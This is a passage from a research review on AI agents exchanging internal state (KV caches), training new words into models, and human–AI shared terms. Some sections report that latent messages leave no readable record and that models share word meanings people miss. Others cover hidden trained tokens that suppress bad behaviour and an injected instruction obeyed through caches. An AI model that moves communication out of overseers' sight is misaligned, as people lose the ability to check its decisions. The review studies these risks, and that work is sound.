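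In the shop, a coding agent might label the payment test "reviewed" to mean that somebody should investigate it. The release agent could just as easily interpret the label as meaning that the test is safe to ignore. The coding agent could instead hand over the relevant lines of the log, which would be the equivalent of removing the wall. The lines take longer to read but need no convention. An operator could also certify the label in advance, as Schoenegger and colleagues propose, but only if both agents are available for the certification test.

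### Handing over a model's internal state

Two agents can communicate without choosing words if one passes part of its internal state to the other. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes methods that send averaged embeddings, activations from the last layer, or a store of intermediate results called the KV cache. To reduce the amount of data sent, it proposes sending only a single layer's part of the cache.

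KV stands for "key" and "value", two lists of numbers that every layer of the model computes for each piece of text. To continue the text, the model computes another list, the query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. Each earlier piece i gets a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the query, kᵢ is the key and d is the number of entries in each. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. It keeps the keys and values in the cache to avoid recomputing them for every new word.

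*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to pass a cache between two copies of one model. The sender reads its material and works on the task, which fills its cache. Software copies this cache and joins it, layer by layer, to the cache of the receiver's own instructions. The receiver then continues as though it had read the sender's text itself. The software also has to adjust the sender's keys, because the model marks the position of each piece by rotating its key through an angle. If the receiver's instructions occupy positions 1 to 200, the software rotates the sender's first key from position 1 to position 201.

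This is simple because copies have the same weights, so the receiver's queries are compatible with the sender's keys. The result only approximates what the receiver would have computed, because the sender built its cache without the receiver's instructions in its context.

Models may differ in their number of layers, the length of their lists and how they mark position. Even if the sizes match, the same number in the same place can have a different role. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, therefore trained a translator between caches. Both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver computes for itself. The translator removes the sender's position marks, matches layers at similar relative depths, converts the keys and values with small networks, and adds the receiver's position marks. It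 is trained this way for 30,000 steps, then for another 2,000 to help the receiver produce correct answers. Each translator works for one pair of models in one direction, so five models would need 20 translators to all exchange caches with one another.

### Reported gains and what causes them

The developers of these systems report gains in accuracy and speed. Jin and colleagues found that teams of agents exchanging caches were 12.0% to 16.5% more accurate than single agents, and used about a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of teams that exchanged text. When only the sender had seen the question, Chen and colleagues' translator beat both text messages and an earlier translator, Cache-to-Cache, in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) report that sending a summary of what the receiver lacked was 8.5 times faster than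 sending text.

Such comparisons do not always isolate the effect of the cache. In one of Jin's tests, two copies of Qwen3-8B answered questions about long documents that had a stray instruction in the middle to reply in Chinese. The receiver followed the instruction 73.3% of the time when it was given a cache and 15.6% of the time when it was given text. The method relies on a cache having nearly the same effect as the text it came from. If that is right, passing on the same text should have worked about as well, so the two conditions probably differed in more than whether the receiver got a cache or text.

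In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, an audit published in August, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) examined the cause directly. They tested LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass caches to copies of themselves, by swapping the cache just before it reached the receiver. The receiver got the right cache, one from a different question, one filled with zeros, or one filled with random numbers with a similar average and spread. If the content of the cache matters, the receiver should do worse with a cache from a different question than with the right one.

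They tested this in two situations. In one, only the sender saw four invented facts, such as which of four made-up names went with the word "zevrlel", and the receiver had to answer a question about them. In the other, the receiver saw an ordinary exam question and could solve it without the sender's help. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen3-8B.

| Cache given to the receiver | Facts that only the sender saw | Medical exam questions |
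|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 75.2% |
| From a different question | 11.1% | 74.8% |
| Same format, but with facts that do not help | 24.3% | not applicable |
| Zeros | 1.8% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers | not reported | 0% |

When the receiver needed the sender's facts, the cache supplied them, whether they were right or wrong. With a cache from a different question, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the answer to that other question, which is why the receiver scored below chance. On the exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, so the receiver depended on having a normal cache, but it made almost no difference which question the cache came from.

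Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with three sizes of Qwen3 on school mathematics and science questions. In all seven combinations of model and task, the advantage of the right cache was statistically smaller than 2.8 points, a limit they chose because the reported average gain of LatentMAS over text is 2.8%. The largest advantage was 1.52 points. With Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, they found no advantage but could not rule out one as large as 2.8 points.

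The transferred state therefore matters when the sender knows something that the receiver needs and cannot see. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted parts of a cache. When the receiver could read the mathematics problem itself, it answered 88.3% correctly with 10 of the cache's 288 parts and 91.7% with the whole cache. When it could not read the problem, its accuracy was still low with 150 parts. A cache could help with a handover in the shop, because the release agent never saw the coding agent's session.

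Even then, the method has to transfer the content. On the test with invented facts, Cache-to-Cache scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with a wrong one, a difference too small to detect. This fits Rossi and colleagues' remark that Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same context. KVComm, which sends only some layers, scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with a wrong one. The audit also does not show that caches are better than words, because putting the facts into the receiver's instructions as plain text scored 100% too. However, Cheng and colleagues included this condition only to check that the task was solvable.

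Another audit found larger effects of content on some ordinary questions. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that caches raised Qwen3-4B's score on hard mathematics problems by 15 points. A cache from a different problem still gave 8.33 of those points, and the right content added the other 6.67. On school mathematics, the right content added 5.17 points with the same model, but receiving a cache at all lowered the score by 6.17, so the total effect was close to zero. Cheng and colleagues' smaller estimate of 1.52 points for the effect of content on school mathematics is more reliable, because they used 500 questions in each of five runs, whereas Zhang and Emu used 100 questions. The result on hard problems is a reason not to extend Cheng's finding to every task that a receiver could attempt alone.

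### What the receiver and the person each get

A receiver with the whole cache does not depend on what the sender chooses to mention. The release agent could look up how often the payment test failed, even if the coding agent would have left this out of its message. But a receiver with the sender's full reasoning may still judge it poorly.

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this by having two agents answer a question separately, then giving one a message from the other. They counted how often a receiver with a wrong answer corrected it after hearing from a sender with the right one, and how often a receiver with the right answer kept it after hearing from a sender with a wrong one. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions.

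| Message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| The sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| The sender's full reasoning in words | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| Activations (StateBridge) | 54.3% | 71.6% | 62.9% |
| KV cache (LatentMAS) | 69.8% | 32.8% | 51.3% |

A receiver that always copied the sender would average 50%, and so would one that never changed its answer. With the LatentMAS cache, the receiver was barely better than that at telling good advice from bad. Full reasoning in words persuaded it more often than the bare answer did, whether the sender was right or wrong. These differences do not show in the estimated accuracy on the whole exam, which stayed between 69.9% and 71.1% with no message, full reasoning or either kind of internal state. Receivers told to verify messages in a structured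 way kept more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones, whatever the medium. Li and colleagues adapted StateBridge and LatentMAS to this test, so the figures do not describe the complete systems.

The usual argument for sending internal state instead of text is that words lose information. Liu (2026) calculates in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, that one token can carry about 15 bits, whereas a single list of activations has room for more than 40,000. But most of that room may hold nothing useful to the receiver. About 2,700 tokens could carry as many bits, which is not much text for an agent that has worked all day. And if a cache comes only from reading a text, a copy of the model could compute the same cache from that text, so sending the cache saves time but adds no information.

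In LatentMAS, agents also reason by feeding their last activations back into the model without turning them into words. A programmer who wanted to know why the agent switched off the payment test would find the edit in the log, but no text from which to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. Liu recommends communicating through internal state when agents are closely connected, share a model and need to be fast, and no user has to see the messages. For work that people must oversee, or that crosses between organisations, Liu recommends words.

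*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes messages that combine internal state, which carries the detail, with a short text giving the agent's commitments. The coding agent could pass on its cache with the sentence "I switched off the payment test; do not release until someone has checked for double charges." A person could read the sentence and hold the agent to it, much as Singh proposed for social commitments.

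The sentence may still leave out something in the cache that changes what the receiver does. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that distinctions without a human name could spread from agent to agent this way and appear only partly in the readable messages, though they have not observed this. To look for such gaps, an engineer could adapt Cheng's method by keeping the sentence the same, replacing the cache with one from a different session, and checking whether the release agent acts differently. If it does, the sentence alone does not determine the decision, and the engineer would have to find out how the cache affects it before relying on the sentence as a record.

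## Experiments that give a language model a new word

A new word is much smaller than a KV cache, and people can use it too, if someone can teach it to the model and find out how the model interprets it. Hewitt and colleagues, who argued that people need new words to understand AI, first tried this with one word for the length of an answer and another for variety. They tested the method more fully with Oyvind Tafjord in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, released in October 2025. Their model followed most of the new words closely but explained them much less reliably.

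### Training a single embedding

Neologism learning adds one token, a unit of text that the model processes as a whole, to the model's vocabulary. The researchers write the token as a name with a tilde, such as "~short", but the model receives only the token's embedding, a list of numbers, and not the letters. The embedding starts as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, such as that of "accurate" or "single". Training changes only this embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

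For each word, the researchers took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, and sampled three answers to each. After each question they added a request containing the word, such as "Give me a ~short answer." A stronger language model wrote the preferred answers, following an English instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected answers showed the usual behaviour of the model being trained. None of the examples defined the word, so the model had to learn its meaning from the answers.

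Let x be the question with the added request. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an answer with the current embedding, and p₀ the probability before training. For the preferred answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r, define

A_c = ln [p(y_c | x) / p₀(y_c | x)]  and  A_r = ln [p(y_r | x) / p₀(y_r | x)]

These measure how much likelier training has made each answer. Training then minimises the average of

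L = −ln σ(β(A_c − A_r)) − ln σ(βA_c)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply L responds to changes in probability. This formula for L is equivalent to the one in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry's (2025) replication, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. The original paper has a plus sign in the first term, apparently by mistake, where the replication has a minus.

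The first term shrinks when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both answers become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster. The second term discourages this because it shrinks only when the preferred answer becomes more likely. With β = 0.2, the value Park and colleagues used, L starts at 1.39. It falls to 0.25 if A_c rises to 10 while A_r stays at zero, but only to 0.82 if A_r falls to −10 while A_c stays at zero.

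### How closely the model follows the words

The researchers trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and tested each word on 100 new questions. They measured success by how far the word moved the model from its default behaviour to the behaviour in the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the new word − default score) / (target score − default score)

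| Concept | Default | Target | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 1,046 words | 36% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 54 words | 105% |
| Single sentences | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 1.9 sentences | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 9.3% of words | 103% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
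| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap. A language model scored the answers out of 10. The poor result for long answers may be due more to Gemma than to the word, since a detailed English instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39% of the same gap. When the researchers used a training objective that only raised the probability of the preferred answers, the average fell to 70%, and the word for using "like" closed only 30% of its gap.

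They then chose five concepts at random from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer models towards a concept. One was "references to islands and geographical locations". An answer about getting promoted might use it by describing the reader as stranded far from the mainland. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the question, and a zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. Answers to prompts with the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, compared with 1.72 to 1.92 for prompts that described the concept in English and 0.4 or less for prompts that left the concept out. Only the word for payments and salaries did clearly worse than its English description, mainly because the answers strayed from the question.

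An embedding can therefore carry a concept, but these concepts did not need a new word, because people had chosen nearly all of them and could already describe them in English. Park and colleagues compared new words with English instructions in another model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to young schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. A larger model may not need training to use a new word. When the original researchers put ten examples of a new word's use in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Flash closed an average of 96% of the gap over five concepts, compared with 46% for Gemma.

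### Combining new words

The researchers trained three new words together to test whether they combine as ordinary words do. The words were "short", "numerical" (for answers with more numbers), and "likely" (for answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher average probability than a reference answer). "Likely" is the closest of the three to a machine's own concept, because nobody had written down what makes an answer probable for Gemini.

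When a prompt asked only for a "likely" answer, the trained word succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for five examples in the prompt. When a prompt asked for all three properties, the harmonic mean of the three success rates was 0.48 for the trained words and 0.39 for the examples. The examples worked better for "short" alone, succeeding 92.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the trained word.

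The model may have learnt "likely" largely as another word for "short". With the trained words, asking only for a short answer produced a likely one 72.2% of the time, more often than asking for a likely one did. The researchers reply that the model does not simply shorten its answers, because only 4% were short when they asked for "numerical" and "likely" together. But only 24.4% of the answers to that combined request were likely. The training data may explain this, since 289 examples were labelled both short and likely, and only 78 both numerical and likely.

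Words that researchers train separately can be harder to combine. When a prompt used two of the original words, which were trained with a single form of request, they closed only 52% of the gap on average. Training on varied phrasings, including negative ones such as "not ~short", raised this to 76%. In the Mistral replication, combining the word for short answers with the word for answers suited to children still produced fairly short answers, but closed only 23.4% of the gap in suitability for children.

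Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, had more success by including combinations of skills in the training. They used 20 new tokens for each skill, such as shifting a row of digits to the right, and trained them on problems that mixed the new skill with familiar ones. Two sets of tokens trained separately then worked together without further training. For one skill, they tested the tokens on problems that paired it with a skill absent from the tokens' training examples. Accuracy was 36% after training on the new skill alone, and 85% when training also included combinations of up to three skills. A coding agent's word for a new kind of test failure would need similar training, because programmers would want to write "probably not" in front of it or ask whether the network caused it.

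### Asking the model what a word means

Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because the researchers left them out of the model's possible outputs. It could still answer questions about them in ordinary English, which the researchers call self-verbalization. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma said that such responses showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Nothing in the training data described the word's effect, so Gemma had generalised, if loosely, from examples to a description.

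A plausible description may still be invented, so the researchers tested descriptions with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured how much of the gap it closed. They tried both single synonyms and longer descriptions. For the longer ones, they asked Gemma 12 questions and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction.

| Concept | Embedding started from | First synonym | Gap closed by the synonym | Gap closed by the long description |
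|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed | −1% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact | 36% | 110% |
| Single sentences | accurate | statement | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary | 2% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched | 17% | 100% |
| Refusal | single | ineffective | 23% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small | 13% | 127% |
| Average | | | 25% | 83% |

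Several of the synonyms seem to come from the word that the embedding started from. For frequent use of "like", Gemma listed "single" and its synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". For short answers it gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that processes images and text. When simply asked about its learnt tokens, that model usually described the token they had started from. Park and colleagues, however, started from "general" and obtained apt synonyms, including "brief" and "succinct" for short answers and "childlike" for answers suited to children. Their model could also write new tokens, and it sometimes invented words such as "Poornessily", perhaps in failed attempts to write the new word.

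The 83% for long descriptions also overstates how well Gemma explained the words. In one reply, Gemma wrongly described flattering responses as almost robotic and overly formal. Several of its other replies praised the user's brilliant mind, and Gemini's summary included an instruction to open with a warm compliment. Gemini could have inferred this from the style of the replies, without a correct description from Gemma. The researchers suspect the same happened with frequent use of "like".

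A description can also raise the score by causing behaviour different from what the word was trained to produce. The stronger model wrote factually wrong or fatally flawed answers to train the word for wrong answers. The instructions in the long description included replying with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, and the description closed 127% of the gap. But a person who relied on it would expect gibberish and might trust a fluent, false answer.

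*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tests descriptions on a harder case. The researchers told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue thousands of number sequences, with results that look ordinary to a person. They then trained 128 embeddings on these sequences and asked the same model to describe the embeddings in words. The model often replied with a generic instruction instead, so their software generated many candidate sentences and kept those that best predicted the numbers.

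In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting description named the animal. With the descriptions as instructions, the model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and 4% with no instruction. The method therefore recovered something that people had put in the data but that a reader could not see there. It selects a description by how well it predicts the data, so a vague description of the right topic is less likely to be chosen.

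In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate such embeddings into English. On more varied tasks, its descriptions kept only 32% of the embeddings' performance on average.

### "Lack" and words that only machines share

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post, describes an informal early experiment in which the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. The researchers first took this for a failure, but "lack" worked well when they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions.

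The researchers call words such as "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on a model as the new word but people see no connection between the two. "Lack" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had not been trained on the new word. The blog post adds that "lack" describes the terse tone of the answers better than "single-sentence" does.

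Not every odd word has this effect. "Record", which Gemma also offered as a synonym for the single-sentence word, did not change the length of its answers. But the researchers rely on their intuition when they claim that people do not hear brevity in "lack", and a person asked for "a lack answer" might also leave things out. Google makes both models, so similar training could explain why they respond alike, and another company's model might respond differently.

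Still, this is a small example of two machines agreeing on a use of "lack" that people do not share. If a test like that of Schoenegger and colleagues asked whether a short reply counts as "a lack answer", Gemma and Gemini could pass it, while a person reading the exchange would miss the point of the request. One agent could influence another in this way using only English words. The experiment does not show that agents would do this unprompted, since Gemma offered "lack" only after the researchers asked for synonyms.

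A trained token is even less accessible to people, because typing its name does not produce its embedding. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use this as a safeguard. Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that contains bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, they place a request for that behaviour before each bad example, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with the request and behaves better when the request is absent. Users can bring the behaviour back by typing the request. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the request with a trained token, which they removed before release.

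In a test with reckless sports advice, researchers gave one model ordinary inoculation with added clean examples. Typing the English request then made 32% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. With the hidden word, the figure was 0.1%. But the behaviour returned when the researchers restored the hidden word, so the method suppresses the behaviour without removing it. The method also failed to prevent harassment or agreement with users' wrong answers.

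### Following a word and recognising its cases

If a concept is a way of sorting cases, a model that has learnt a word for it should also recognise new cases. A request such as "Give me a ~short answer" tests only whether the model follows the word. Africa and Holmes tested recognition in two smaller models by asking whether a new text showed the concept and which of two texts showed more of it. When a word was trained only through "Give me" requests, recognition failed in 11 of 12 trials. By analogy, a coding agent might write a flaky test on request but be unable to pick one out of a list of failures.

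Africa and Holmes then trained the words directly on such questions, and trained the model to write the new word. In three larger models, nearly all the words reached at least 93% accuracy at recognising and comparing cases. Writing the word as the name for a case was harder, with accuracy as low as 44% for some words.

The models also explained the words poorly. When Africa and Holmes asked what the word for reckless sports advice meant, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", and gave "risky" and "careless" only seven times in 90 replies. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo gave "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word the embedding had started from. These were one-word answers, and a longer interview might have produced better ones, but they show that a model can sort cases well with a word and still give a misleading account of what it means.

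A programmer who wants to adopt an agent's word for a new kind of test failure should therefore watch which new failures the agent applies it to, then give the agent's definition to a colleague and see whether the colleague picks out the same ones. This is safer than relying on the definition. Plug-in evaluation cannot replace the test with a colleague, because it measures how a description affects a model, not what a person learns from it.

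## Studies of people learning from and talking with machines

Studies of what people can learn from machines, or how well the two understand each other, need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive. Most are therefore small, but some of their results differ sharply from those of tests in which models talk only to other models.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learnt chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for concepts that people lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They released a first version as a preprint in October 2023.

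The program combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out continuations. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its entry and adding up the products gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. The list then has to satisfy

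v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The method favours lists where most entries are zero, which keeps irrelevant activations out of the concept. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The positions came from AlphaZero's own games, where two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, rated different moves as best. An idea that distinguishes the two versions is probably one that AlphaZero learnt late.

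The researchers next tested whether each concept was teachable, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

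A concept also had to be new, so the researchers checked whether activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. However, the second filter only compares games, so it may pass an idea that grandmasters know but have never had occasion to play.

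The four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The puzzles were not labeled by concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
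|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect, a split at least this uneven between rises and falls would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with this pattern of rises and falls, the standard error over the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain could still be more than twice the standard error, but the 13 concepts come from only four people.

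The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions might have improved just as much by getting used to its style. The researchers made this comparison with the student network but not with people. They acknowledge that the lessons may have led the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were only four per concept.

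If the gain is real, it shows that somebody can learn such concepts, but four people are too few to estimate how often this works. All four were also ranked in the top 0.004% of players worldwide. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn these concepts, and they suggest that other learners may need different teaching. The study therefore gives little indication of whether an ordinary programmer could learn a coding agent's way of sorting failures from a few examples.

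### Learning a concept without a word for it

One of the concepts shows how hard they are to describe. In its first puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed Black's king, which later let White sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

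The grandmaster could explain individual moves in the second puzzle, such as how the queen protected one square and kept a knight off another. He called part of the plan "not natural". But explaining the moves does not identify what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description could fit many plans, and they concede that the exact link between the examples may not be clear. They chose to teach with puzzles so that they would not need words, and they note that a truly new concept may require a new term.

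If a concept is an ability to sort cases or choose moves, the players may have learned part of one without being able to name it. The researchers could have tested whether the players could put it into words by asking one grandmaster to teach it to another without showing any of the puzzles.

A study of another chess network offers some support for the idea that strong play depends on unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). The deeper layers might still represent these concepts in a form that their method missed.

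### How people arrive at shared terms

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero for clarification, but people in conversation usually settle on a term together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how they do this in *Referring as a collaborative process*. A director had 12 abstract figures, called tangrams, in a particular order, and a matcher had to arrange the same figures in that order. They could talk freely but could not see each other's figures. Each pair did this six times, with a different order each time. In the first round, one director said that a figure resembled someone trying to climb stairs and described the position of each foot. Descriptions became much shorter over the six rounds.

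In this account, the director begins by offering a noun phrase. The matcher can accept it by letting the conversation continue. Otherwise, they repair, expand or replace the phrase until both accept it. Both try to keep their joint effort low. A long first description makes shorter ones possible later, because both partners remember what they agreed on.

Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and holds between particular partners, unlike a convention, which a whole community shares. All programmers can use "flaky", but "the double-click one" might mean the payment test only to two people who have spent an afternoon on it. A pact can also affect how people describe other things. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), people described 20 figures alone, played a game with a partner about ten others, then described the original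 20 again. Their agreements from the game carried over to those 20 figures, which they had never discussed.

### Language models in the same task

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. The partners took turns describing one of ten figures. The other partner picked a figure without being able to reply, and both then saw the right answer. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks.

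| Pair | Correct picks, first block | Correct picks, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | fell from 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | fell from 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last block |

After 40 rounds of practice, a person and GPT-5 still failed to communicate about three times in ten, although each did well with a partner of its own kind. A test with models alone would have found almost perfect communication.

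Some of the difference was in style. People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 tended to list shapes and angles. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and very short descriptions. In its games with people, messages became as short as those between two people, and accuracy rose somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues suspect that two copies of GPT-5 interpret the figures with the same biases, which people do not share. With the new instructions, 59% of participants took GPT-5 for a person, compared with 12% before, so people may not notice why they and GPT-5 are failing to understand each other.

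Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, stayed closer to the original experiment. Over four rounds, a director described 12 baskets and a matcher arranged them, and both could write as much as they liked. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round.

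These declines probably overstate the problem with language, because GPT-5.2 sometimes began describing the baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off its reasoning to keep its replies fast. In follow-up runs with reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 placed 92% to 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round, but the researchers ran each setting at most twice, so these results are tentative. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and a model from another company generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, which fits the suspicion that copies benefit from being alike.

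### Agreement that does not depend on the partner

Two partners can use the same words without having agreed on them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recorded games between 42 pairs of people. The agents found the right figure in 95% of rounds, and the people in 99.8%. Towards the end of a session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents used about 90%.

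To see whether shared wording came from a shared history, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage. Both speakers in an artificial pair knew the figure but had never discussed it with each other. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For the agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. The agents used the same words because they were the same model describing the same figure, and their descriptions were so long that some overlap was almost certain.

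This complicates the claim by Jones and colleagues that the rise from 56% to 99% is a sign that copies of GPT-5 form real conventions. The rise suggests that the copies used their history, since both saw the right answer after every round. But they could have succeeded by repeating a long description and looking up which figure it had gone with, whereas people go further and shorten the description. Wang's agents had less opportunity than people to shorten their descriptions, because each figure came up an average of 1.7 times per session for the agents and 3.9 times for people.

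The finding about people is robust, having appeared in speech and typed chat, and among students and paid online workers. *TRACE* (2026) cites another example, in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds while pairs of five leading models showed no comparable improvement. The findings about models come mostly from GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and later models may behave differently.

### Training a model to be brief

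Speaking and listening at length tires people, so they have a reason to be brief that models lack. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be brief. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guessed which picture each one described. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over longer ones and ones that had failed.

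People acted as listeners in tests of the trained speaker. Over the course of a game, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. For tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to versions without the training. Training for both success and brevity was necessary. A speaker trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer, and one trained only for brevity was harder to understand.

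Practice with a model listener prepared the speaker for people in this study, but the researchers could establish this only by testing it with people. Each game had only four pictures, and the model always spoke while the person listened, so it never had to adopt a person's term. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), researchers had earlier trained language models on examples from television scripts, in which characters mention the same things repeatedly. The models then shortened their messages by up to 26% in a game that used words instead of pictures.

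*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a way to measure whether terms pass in both directions. A person and an AI solve several puzzles with recurring pieces, and software sorts their noun phrases into those used only by the person, only by the AI, or by both. As Wang's artificial pairs show, the shared group would also include words that both would have used anyway.

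### Obstacles beyond the picture games

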